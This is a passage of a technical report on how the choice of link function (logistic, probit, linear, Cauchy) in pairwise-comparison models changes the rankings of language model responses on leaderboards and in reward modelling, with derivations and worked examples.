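# Link functions other than the logistic for ranking language model responses from pairwise judgements

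## Pairwise judgements, scores and link functions

Most prompts have no answer key, so developers and evaluators often show a judge, either a person or another language model, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A statistical model then turns many such verdicts into scores, which are used to produce a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their scores. This function is called the model's link function. Other functions can replace the logistic, and some methods do not use scores.

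### Collecting the judgements

The best-known public collection of human judgements comes from Arena, a website launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and then learns which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they ask for comparisons because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading scale, and a comparison needs no scale. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, covering more than 50 models.

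The site collected these votes unevenly, matching models of similar strength more often because the outcomes of those contests are less certain. The fit then weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was selected, so that the scores refer to an even spread of pairs. The comparison design is the choice of which pairs to compare and how often. It matters for the ranking when the statistical model is wrong, but would hardly matter if that model were exactly right and votes were plentiful.

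AI judges do the same work at a cost orders of magnitude lower, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026). Their verdicts match human ones fairly well. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), strong models agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time. But their verdicts also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner every time. Swapping the order flipped the verdict in 24 per cent of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53 per cent for the least consistent. Some of these flips presumably happen because the judge has no real preference between the two answers and has little but position to go on. The common remedy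 is to ask once in each order and combine the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adopts it after finding inconsistent verdicts in 25 per cent of pairs for one small model and 76 per cent for another. AI judges are also known to favour longer answers, though among the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* this bias was strong in the cheap models and absent in the frontier ones.

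### Leaderboards and rewards

A leaderboard ranks whole models and gives each one score that summarises its results over all prompts. Arena's *FAQ* says that the site still converts votes into Bradley–Terry ratings and counts only votes on anonymous pairs. The ratings use chess's Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in late November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520, and a model in joint eighteenth place had 1,490. A lead of seven points corresponds to a win rate of 51 per cent, and the 37 points between first and eighteenth place to about 55 per cent, so most of the contests that decide the top of the table are close to even.

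The other use is training. Reinforcement learning teaches a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and for something like a helpful answer nobody knows how to write that reward down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers it from people's judgements instead. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to work from 2011 on learning from preferences between behaviours. With a language model, the developer samples pairs of responses, collects a verdict on each pair and fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response y and returns a number r(y). The developer then trains the language model, or "policy", to make the following quantity as large as possible:

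average of r(y) − β · KL(policy, reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The optimal policy gives each response its reference probability times exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a gap of 2 between two rewards thus multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by about 7.4. Training uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, while leaderboard readers mostly look at the order of the scores.

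### The general model

Write P(y beats z) for the preference probability: the share of judgements, for one prompt, in which the judge prefers y to z. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. The general score model, in the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is

P(y beats z) = F(r(y) − r(z))

where the link function F is increasing and satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t). This condition makes the two sides' chances add up to one, and it makes equal scores mean an even contest. It also leaves no room for an effect of presentation order, which is one reason to average an AI judge's verdicts over both orders before fitting anything.

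The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the zero point has to be set by convention. Chatbot Arena set it by fixing the score of one model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, 2025). The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every score and stretching F to twice its width gives the same probabilities.

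The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed judgements most probable. This means minimising the sum of −log F(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. For the logistic curve, each term becomes log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))). Leaderboards and reward models both use this loss, but a leaderboard fits one score per model, while a reward model has to score responses outside its training data.

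### Noise behind the curve

Psychologists and economists often derive F from the random-utility model. In this model, a judge who reads y perceives its score as r(y) + ε(y), where ε(y) is a random error, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Response y beats z when ε(z) − ε(y) is smaller than r(y) − r(z), so F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two errors.

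Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, write the same relation as an integral. If G is the distribution function of a single error and g its density, then

F(t) = ∫ G(x + t) g(x) dx

If the error on y is x, then y wins when the error on z is below x + t, which happens with probability G(x + t). The integral averages this probability over all values of x.

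If the errors are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance ½, F can be found without integration because the difference of two such errors is also normal. Its variance is ½ + ½ = 1, so F is the standard normal distribution function Φ. This is the Thurstone model, also known as the probit model.

The logistic curve comes from the Gumbel distribution, G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), a skewed bell shape with a longer tail to the right. Its density is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)), so the integral becomes

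F(t) = ∫ exp(−e^(−x) · e^(−t)) · e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)) dx

Now put u = e^(−x). The factor e^(−x) dx turns into du (the minus sign reverses the limits), and u runs from 0 to infinity:

F(t) = ∫ exp(−u · (1 + e^(−t))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a psychological explanation from 1967 that makes the two kinds of noise less arbitrary. In this account, a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the error tends to a normal distribution, which gives the Thurstone model. If the strongest stimulus determines the sensation, the error tends to an extreme-value distribution such as the Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. Pairwise data reveal at most F, not the errors, so the explanation motivates a choice of F but is not evidence for it.

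The formula also does not distinguish between two sources of noise, inconsistency within a judge and disagreement between judges. A preference probability of 60 per cent can mean that every judge would choose y six times in ten, or that six judges in ten would always choose y and the rest never would.

### Where the models came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the noisy-comparison model with normal errors in 1927. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo separately derived the logistic model in a 1929 paper (some references give 1928) on rating chess players. He gave each player a positive playing strength s and set the chance that y beats z to s(y) / (s(y) + s(z)). Substituting s = e^r turns this into the logistic function of r(y) − r(z). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work, and it was named after them. In 1959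 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the relative odds of picking one option over another should not depend on what other options are available, so part of the literature uses the name Bradley–Terry–Luce. Hamilton and colleagues count many further derivations. The formula is now the default for language models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley–Terry fit as the canonical way to build a reward model.

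### Four link functions side by side

The table compares the logistic and probit curves with two extremes. The linear link rises in a straight line until it reaches a win probability of 1. The Cauchy link, which comes from a very heavy-tailed distribution, approaches 1 extremely slowly. The columns for 60, 90 and 99 per cent give the score gap needed for that win rate under each link.

| Link | F(t) | Inverse | Chance of an upset at a large gap t | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99% gap ÷ 60% gap |
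|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) | log(p / (1 − p)) | about e^(−t) | 0.405 | 2.197 | 4.595 | 11.3 |
| Probit (Thurstone) | Φ(t) | Φ⁻¹(p) | about e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)) | 0.253 | 1.282 | 2.326 | 9.2 |
| Linear (uniform) | ½ + t, for t from −½ to ½ | p − ½ | zero from t = ½ on | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.490 | 4.9 |
| Cauchy | ½ + arctan(t) / π | tan(π(p − ½)) | about 1 / (πt) | 0.325 | 3.078 | 31.821 | 97.9 |

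The unit of the scores is arbitrary, so 4.595 and 2.326 can't be meaningfully compared, but the values in the last column can. Under the linear link, a 99 per cent win rate corresponds to a quality gap about five times as large as a 60 per cent win rate does; under the Cauchy link, it is nearly a hundred times as large. The logistic and probit links fall close together between these extremes. Near 50 per cent all four curves are almost straight, so the choice of link has little effect on a set of evenly matched models and much more on one that includes very weak or very strong models.

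The linear link fits the formula F(r(y) − r(z)), but it cannot come from a model in which noisy judges add independent, identically distributed errors to the two scores. It requires the difference of the two errors to be uniform, and the difference of such errors never is. The characteristic function of their difference is a squared modulus, so it cannot be negative, whereas that of the uniform distribution takes negative values. Uniform errors on each response give a triangular distribution for the difference and a curved F.

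### Two assumptions in one model

The Bradley–Terry model makes two separate assumptions, which critics often conflate. The first is that each response can be given a single score so that some increasing function of the difference between two responses' scores reproduces every preference probability. The second is that this function is logistic.

The assumption that each response has a single score is the more restrictive one. A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities, but the scores supply only n − 1 free parameters (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For 20 responses, that is 190 probabilities and 19 parameters. The main testable consequence is strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This follows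 because both score gaps are zero or positive, so the gap from A to C is at least as large as either, and F is increasing. The rule holds for every link function, so data that violate it are evidence against all of them. Some sets of probabilities satisfy the rule even though no combination of scores and F produces them.

The logistic link adds an exact rule for combining results across pairs, which is to multiply the odds. If A beats B in 90 per cent of judgements and B beats C in 90 per cent, the odds are nine to one in each case, and the logistic predicts that A beats C in 98.8 per cent. The probit predicts 99.5 per cent and the Cauchy 94.9, while the linear link reaches its upper limit and predicts 100. With 60 per cent in place of 90, all four predictions lie between 68.3 and 70.0 per cent, and distinguishing even the lowest from the highest would take thousands of votes on each pair.

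A model can keep the scores and replace the logistic function, either with another fixed curve, as Thurstone's does, or with one estimated from the data. It can also keep the logistic function and let the log-odds depend on the pair as a whole, without requiring them to be a difference of two scores. *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard code that LMArena released in 2025, does this to a small degree in an extension that adds contextual features, which the site uses to control for style. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models goes further. Suppose there are three equally large groups of judges, each following its own Bradley–Terry model with very wide score gaps, and their orders are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Over the whole population, A beats B about two times in three, B beats C as often, and C beats A as often. No scores can reproduce these averages under any link function, even though each group follows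 a logistic model.

A model is misspecified when no choice of scores makes it reproduce the true preference probabilities. Changing the link function F can fix this only if the single-score assumption holds. If that assumption fails, each link function gives a different approximation to the data, and the resulting rankings can differ.

### Voting terms

Several ways of ranking responses use the preference probabilities directly, without F. Their names come from voting theory. In the invented example below, each entry is the percentage of judgements in which the row's response beats the column's.

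| | A | B | C | D | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55.0 | 3 |
| B | 45 | – | 60 | 90 | 65.0 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 40 | – | 60 | 48.3 | 1 |
| D | 45 | 10 | 40 | – | 31.7 | 0 |

A response's Borda score is its average preference probability against the responses it is compared with, here the unweighted average of its row. Its Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. B has the highest Borda score because it beats D by a wide margin. A has the highest Copeland score because it beats every other response, though narrowly. A response that beats every other by majority is called the Condorcet winner. Removing a response can change the order of the remaining Borda scores, but it doesn't change the majority between any two remaining responses. Without D, A would average 55 and B 52.5, so A would rank above B.

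Suppose that C beat A by 55 to 45 instead of losing by that margin. A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, so there would be no Condorcet winner. The Smith set, which covers such cases, is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group by majority. Here it would consist of A, B and C, all of which beat D. In the actual table it contains only A.

The majorities in the printed table give the order A, B, C, D with no cycle, but the table violates strong stochastic transitivity. A beats B 55 per cent of the time and B beats D 90 per cent of the time, so under any score model A must beat D at least 90 per cent of the time. In the table, A beats D only 55 per cent of the time. A score model can therefore be wrong even when the majorities form a consistent order.

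### Link functions and preference transforms

A second function appears in the literature on training, and it is easy to confuse with F. The preference transform Ψ acts on a preference probability before someone averages it or uses it as a payoff. It belongs to an objective called ΨPO, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states as follows: choose the policy that maximises

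average of Ψ(P(y beats z)) − β · KL(policy, reference policy)

where y comes from the policy in training and z from a fixed policy that supplies the opponents. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function from probabilities to real numbers.

If Ψ is the inverse of the logistic, log(p / (1 − p)), and Bradley–Terry holds, then Ψ(P(y beats z)) equals r(y) − r(z). Averaging over z gives r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the same as that of RLHF and of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If Ψ is the identity function, the result is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes to Azar and colleagues. The reward for a response is then its average probability of being preferred to responses from the fixed policy,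 which is its Borda score against that policy. If Ψ were a step function equal to 1 above one half and 0 below, the reward would be the share of opponents that the response beats by majority, which is a Copeland score up to scale.

The inverse of any link function can serve as Ψ, but Ψ can also be a function that is not the inverse of a link, such as the step function. F is a hypothesis about judges that their judgements can contradict, whereas Ψ is a decision about what to reward. The ΨPO objective therefore makes sense even when no scores fit the probabilities.

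The term "link function" can refer to either of two maps that are inverses of each other. In statistics it usually means the map from probabilities to score differences, which Hamilton and colleagues write as F. Halpern and colleagues use it for the map from score differences to probabilities, which Makur and Singh write as F and call a "choice function". A "logit link" in one paper and a "logistic link" in another are therefore the same model, with each name referring to a different one of the two maps. It is safer to identify the function by its input than by its name. In this report, the input is a score difference for F and a probability for Ψ.

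## Why the link function can change the ranking

The link function can reverse a ranking in two ways. Maximum likelihood estimation fits scores to make predicted win rates match the observed ones. When no scores match every observed win rate, the link function determines how the fit balances errors across pairs. Even when some scores do match them all, the link function determines how large a score gap each win rate implies, and therefore the order of two responses that judges never compared directly.

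### What a fit balances

Suppose judges compared response y with an opponent z in n judgements, and y won a share P of them. Write d for the score difference r(y) − r(z). The pair then contributes

n · [P log F(d) + (1 − P) log(1 − F(d))]

to the log-likelihood. Raising r(y) slightly changes this contribution at the rate

n · [P · F′(d) / F(d) − (1 − P) · F′(d) / (1 − F(d))]

which simplifies to n · w(d) · (P − F(d)), where

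w(d) = F′(d) / (F(d) · (1 − F(d)))

At the best fit no small change in a score raises the likelihood, so for every response y

sum over opponents of n · w(d) · (P − F(d)) = 0

The term P − F(d) is the proportion of judgements y won minus the proportion the model predicts. Each difference pushes y's score up or down, and at the best fit these effects cancel. The number of judgements n and the weight w(d) both multiply the difference, so a larger weight acts like additional judgements of that pair.

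For the logistic, F′ = F(1 − F), so w(d) equals 1 everywhere and an error of one percentage point in the predicted win rate counts the same in every contest. For other links, the weight depends on how lopsided the contest is. The table gives the weight at four predicted win rates, relative to its value in an even contest.

| Link | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
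| Probit | 1 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.69 |
| Linear | 1 | 1.33 | 2.78 | 25.3 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.025 |

The differences come from the tails of the link functions. At a large gap, w(d) is close to the rate at which upsets become rarer as the gap grows. Under the logistic, that rate is constant. Under the probit, it rises roughly in proportion to the gap, so a few more upsets than expected are strong evidence that the gap is smaller. Under the Cauchy, upsets stay fairly common at any gap, so extra upsets barely change the scores.

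The weight w(d) is easy to confuse with w(d) · F′(d), which measures how precisely one comparison locates the score gap. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives this second quantity for the logistic and the probit. It falls in lopsided contests under both links. At a 99 per cent win rate, it is 4 per cent of its even-contest value for the logistic and 11 per cent for the probit. A lopsided contest therefore reveals little about the exact gap, even though the probit puts more weight on a miss there.

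Finite scores do not always exist, because raising the score of a response that has never lost always improves the fit. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, proves the general rule for when they exist under any continuous, strictly increasing link F: within each group of responses that comparisons connect, a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. The paper also shows that the fit is unique, up to a shift of all the scores, if the comparisons connect all the responses and F is strictly log-concave, meaning that log F bends downwards everywhere. The logistic and the probit meet this condition. According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), log-concavity also makes the fit computable in polynomial time. The Cauchy link is not log-concave, so its likelihood may have several peaks.

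### Bradley–Terry ranks by Borda score

Suppose that judges compare every pair equally often. With w(d) = 1, the balance condition for the logistic becomes

sum over opponents of P(y beats z) = sum over opponents of F(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score times the number of opponents. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself, turns the right side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of F(t − r(z)) over all the responses z, including y. The function f is the same for every response and strictly increasing, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score, and the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the Borda ranking.

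The proof works for any preference probabilities that allow finite scores, including cyclic ones, so it does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. The proof fails for links other than the logistic because the weight w(r(y) − r(z)) stays inside the sum, so wins against different opponents count differently.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of observed and expected wins back to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the model had generated the data. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009), and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in 2024.

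*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what the theorem implies. Two of five people rank red above green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 of its 10 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

The logistic is the only link function for which win totals carry all the information in the data about the scores, a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber that Hamilton and colleagues present. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results leaves everyone's win total unchanged, so the likelihood must not change either. The log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must therefore sum to zero. This is the rule of multiplying odds that defines the logistic, or Bradley–Terry,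 model.

The theorem depends on two conditions. First, Halpern and colleagues prove it for pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. Some responses may appear more often than others under this design, and the Borda score weights opponents by how often they appear. Under other uneven designs, the relationship between win rates and fitted scores can fail. Second, each response must have its own free score, whereas a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

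### When the link makes no difference

If judges compare all pairs equally often and the preference probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, every log-concave link function gives the same ranking.

The first step is to show that if a majority prefers response A to response B, then A does at least as well as B against any third response C. If B beats C, strong stochastic transitivity implies that A beats C at least as often as B does. If C beats both, it implies that C beats B at least as often as it beats A. If A beats C and C beats B, then A already does better against C than B does.

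The second step is an exchange argument that Noothigattu and colleagues use for a related result. Suppose a fit gave B a higher score than A. Swapping the two scores would improve the fit to the A–B pair, because the response that wins more often would then have the higher score. For the same reason, the fit to contests with any third response would improve or stay the same. The original scores were therefore not the best fit. A and B cannot have equal scores either, because subtracting B's balance condition from A's would then leave a positive number instead of zero.

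Neither step uses log-concavity, which only guarantees a single best fit. The Cauchy link therefore gives the same order, provided that the fit is the global maximum of its likelihood and no preference probability is 0 or 1. Ranking the responses by pairwise majorities or by Borda scores also gives this order. The link still affects the sizes of the gaps between the fitted scores, which training uses.

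The exchange argument also applies to a single pair of responses. If A beats B and does at least as well as B against every other response, no increasing link can rank B above A, whatever the rest of the data. So when every pair is compared equally often, changing the link can reorder two responses only if the one that loses their direct comparison does better than the winner against some other response. How often this happens in real judgements has to be measured.

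### Example 1: every pair compared equally often

In an invented example with three responses, A beats B in 55 per cent of judgements, A beats C in 90 per cent and B beats C in 99 per cent. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least 99 per cent of the time.

We can find which of A and B ranks higher by fitting the scores with the two tied and then checking whether the net pull on A is up or down. With A and B tied at a distance d above C, the balance condition for C requires F(d) to equal 0.945, the average of 0.90 and 0.99. The contest with B then pulls A up by w(0) × (0.55 − 0.50), and the contest with C pulls it down by w(d) × (0.945 − 0.90). A ranks above B if the upward pull is larger. For log-concave links this check is conclusive, because the likelihood has one peak and it must lie on the side towards which the pull points.

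The table gives the two pulls for each link. Its last column shows how often A would have to beat B for them to tie in the ranking, if the other two rates stayed the same.

| Link | w(0) × 0.05 | w(d) × 0.045 | First | A–B rate at which the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.050 | 0.045 | A | 54.5% |
| First to two points | 0.075 | 0.077 | B | 55.2% |
| Probit | 0.080 | 0.096 | B | 56.0% |
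| Linear | 0.200 | 0.866 | B | 71.6% |
| Cauchy | 0.064 | 0.008 | A | 50.6% |

The logistic link ranks A first, as do the Borda scores (72.5 for A and 72.0 for B). The probit link ranks B first because it gives B's near-perfect record against C, and A's weaker one, about a third more weight relative to the direct comparisons between A and B. The linear link would keep B first even if A won 70 per cent of those direct comparisons, while the Cauchy link would put A first with almost any majority over B.

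The second row uses a link from a family due to the statistician Hal Stern and described in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026). Two players earn points at random, each at a rate of e raised to the player's score, and the first to earn s points wins. With s = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Increasing s to 2 is enough to put B first.

Win totals alone do not determine the probit ranking. Out of 100 judgements per pair, A wins 145 in total, B 144 and C 11. If the rates change so that A beats B 51 per cent of the time, A beats C 94 per cent and B beats C 95 per cent, the totals stay the same, and so do the logistic scores. Under the probit, however, the pull is now 0.016 towards A and 0.011 towards B, so A moves back to first place.

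The full fits differ only slightly. With C at zero, the logistic scores are 2.853 for A and 2.835 for B, and the probit scores are 1.589 and 1.611. The logistic predicts that A beats B in 50.5 per cent of judgements, and the probit predicts 49.1 per cent. Their predictions for the other two contests differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Both models' predictions are between four and six percentage points away from each observed rate, so on these data the choice between the models affects accuracy less than the error common to both.

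The example helps reconcile two claims. Hamilton and colleagues say that logistic and probit fits are usually very similar in practice. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) calls it "folklore" that different models predict about equally well, but finds that the choice of model can significantly affect the parameter estimates. In the example, the different links give nearly the same predictions but order the two best responses differently.

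Sampling error would usually hide an effect this small. A's lead under the logistic would need about 44,000 judgements per pair to exceed two standard errors. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random three-response tables, all with a consistent majority order and equal numbers of comparisons, and counted how often the fitted order overrode a majority. This happened in 16.6 per cent of tables for Bradley–Terry, where the exact value is one in six, and in 17.8 per cent for the Thurstone model. In such tables the probit overrides every majority that the logistic does, and a few more, so the two orders differ in only about 1 per cent of these tables. This figure is only a rough guide, because real judgements are not uniformly random and larger sets of responses have more pairs that could switch.

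The comparison design can also change the order. If judges compared A with B less than 90 per cent as often as they made each of the other two comparisons, the logistic would also put B first. If they made the A–B comparison at least 21 per cent more often than the others, the probit would put A first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, for Bradley–Terry, the training loss is, up to a constant, the average divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model is wrong, it therefore fits the most frequent pairs best.

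The ranking also depends on how the results are combined. Averaging the log-odds of each response's contests, as some training objectives do, would put B first even with the logistic link.

### Example 2: two perfect fits with opposite orders

The second example has four responses and only three compared pairs. A beats C in 99 per cent of judgements, B beats D in 90 per cent and D beats C in 90 per cent. Nobody has compared A with B.

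Any of the four links can fit these data exactly. Each compared pair gets a score gap of F⁻¹(P), and the gaps cannot conflict because the pairs form no closed loop. A's lead over C is one of these gaps, while B's lead over C is the sum of two.

| Link | A above C | B above C | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.60 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | A |
| Probit | 2.33 | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | B |
| Linear | 0.49 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 | B |
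| Cauchy | 31.8 | 3.08 + 3.08 = 6.16 | A |

The link function determines how much larger a score gap an overwhelming win rate implies than a moderate one. The gap implied by a 99 per cent win rate is 2.09 times the gap implied by a 90 per cent win rate under the logistic, and 1.82 times under the probit. A beats C 99 per cent of the time, and B is two of the 90 per cent gaps above C, so A ranks just above B under the logistic and below B under the probit. Two such gaps imply a win rate against C of 98.8 per cent under the logistic and 99.5 per cent under the probit, and A's observed 99 per cent lies between these.

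Unlike the first example, this one violates no transitivity rule, and the judges may follow a score model perfectly. If that model is the probit, a logistic fit will put A and B in the wrong order no matter how many judgements of these three pairs it uses, even though its predictions for those pairs will be flawless.

No statistical test on these data can distinguish the two models, because both reproduce every observed rate and so have the same likelihood. Makur and Singh restrict their goodness-of-fit test to the pairs that judges compared, since data on those pairs cannot show whether the remaining pairs would follow the model. Connecting n responses requires at least n − 1 compared pairs, and with only that many, a score model with a fixed link can fit the observed rates exactly. Only data on additional pairs, which form loops of comparisons, can contradict the model.

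New judgements can help decide between the two link functions, and comparing A with B, the responses whose order is in doubt, requires the fewest. The logistic predicts that A would beat B in 55.0 per cent of judgements, and the probit predicts 40.6 per cent. About 130 judgements would separate these predictions with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. A clear majority for A or B would also establish their order without any link function. Comparing B with C would also test the links, but distinguishing their predictions of 98.8 and 99.5 per cent would take about 1,800 judgements.

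Without such judgements, the data don't determine the order of A and B, but a fixed link still produces a definite order, which hides the uncertainty. Yamasaki argues that a link learned from the data is more likely to give an exact tie when the comparisons are insufficient to rank two items. A tie would summarise these data more fairly than either ranking in the table.

The disagreement between the logistic and the probit depends on large gaps between responses. Suppose one response is two steps above C in a chain of comparisons, and a second has been compared with C directly. The two links rank these responses differently only if the second response's win rate against C falls between the rates that the links imply for the first. The table shows these ranges for three step sizes.

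| Each of the two steps | Implied by the logistic | Implied by the probit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The last range spans fewer percentage points than the middle one, but the odds more than double across it, from 81:1 to about 192:1. Many win rates could fall in such a range when strong responses almost always beat a weak one.

### Why language model comparisons are sparse

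Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical as the number of responses grows. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, though 999 well-chosen pairs are enough to connect them. Fang and colleagues note that researchers analyzing large comparison sets therefore usually assume the compared pairs form a sparse but connected network, since a disconnected network can't produce a single overall ranking.

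A language model can generate a practically unlimited number of responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that human feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons, made by a small subset of evaluators. In the extreme case, judges have compared a response with only one other. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, if each of the two has won at least once, the fit places the response exactly F⁻¹(P) away from that opponent, regardless of the other data. Its position relative to all the other responses then depends on the link, and its own comparisons can't be used to check that position.

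Many preference datasets record one pair of responses for each prompt. If each response has its own free score, all links agree on which of the two is better. But a reward model scores new responses through parameters shared across prompts, and the link sets the relative sizes of the score gaps from which the model learns those parameters. Depending on the link, a feature that appears in one overwhelming win can therefore gain more or less reward than two features that each appear in a moderate win, just as A and B change places in the second example.

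Leaderboards are better connected, since a few hundred models can share millions of votes, but they still rely partly on chains of comparisons. Chatbot Arena's focus on close matches, for example, leaves fewer direct contests between strong and weak models, and a new model may have met only some of the older ones. Link functions disagree less over chains of nearly even contests than over chains of lopsided ones, but the disagreement grows with the length of the chain. If each model in a chain beats the next 60 per cent of the time, then after five steps the first model's implied win rate against the last is 88.4 per cent under the logistic and 89.7 per cent under the probit. A model known only from an 89 per cent win rate against the last model would therefore rank above the first under the logistic and below it under the probit.

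## The case for keeping the logistic link

Supporters of the logistic link can concede that real judgements violate the Bradley–Terry model and still argue that a logistic fit finds the best available approximation, that training mostly depends on getting the order of responses right, and that common labelling practice makes the fit agree with majority judgements. Several of these arguments apply equally well to other link functions, so they support the logistic as an acceptable choice more than as the best one.

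### The closest logistic model

Pukdee and colleagues start from a large sample of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and assume nothing about how judges reached their verdicts. Write P for the true probability that y beats z, and Q for the logistic prediction from their scores. Group the triples in which y won with those in which z won, and the expected loss on this pair is

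−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

The first term on the right, H(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P), is the entropy of the verdict, which does not depend on the scores. The second, KL(P ‖ Q) = P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − Q)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when Q equals P. Averaging over pairs, weighted by how often judges compare them, gives the projection theorem already mentioned, that the scores minimising the Bradley–Terry loss are those of the logistic model with the smallest average divergence from the true probabilities. If some scores reproduce every true probability and the reward model can represent them, the best fit recovers those probabilities on all the pairs that judges compare.

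The theorem describes the minimum of the loss with unlimited data from one fixed distribution. To test whether training reaches that minimum, Pukdee and colleagues simulated 16 items whose preference probabilities no scores can reproduce, but for which they knew the closest Bradley–Terry model. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 triples, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as far as it fell when the Bradley–Terry model was true. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 when the model was true. More data brought the fitted model closer to the best Bradley–Terry approximation but could not remove the difference between that approximation and the true probabilities.

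The derivation does not use the shape of the logistic. If Q comes from the normal distribution function instead, the same steps show that a probit fit finds the closest probit model. The theorem therefore supports maximum likelihood but does not determine which family of models to project onto.

Which model is "closest" also depends on the measure of distance. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores as a least-squares fit to the log-odds of each pair. This fit also exists whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. When the data cover every pair, it ranks responses by their average log-odds. It therefore puts B first in the earlier example with A, B and C, while the closest model in Kullback–Leibler divergence puts A first.

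*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives consistency guarantees for preference learning that hold under misspecification, with extra terms for the approximation error. It still assumes one global scoring function, which it acknowledges cannot capture cyclic preferences.

### What only the logistic offers

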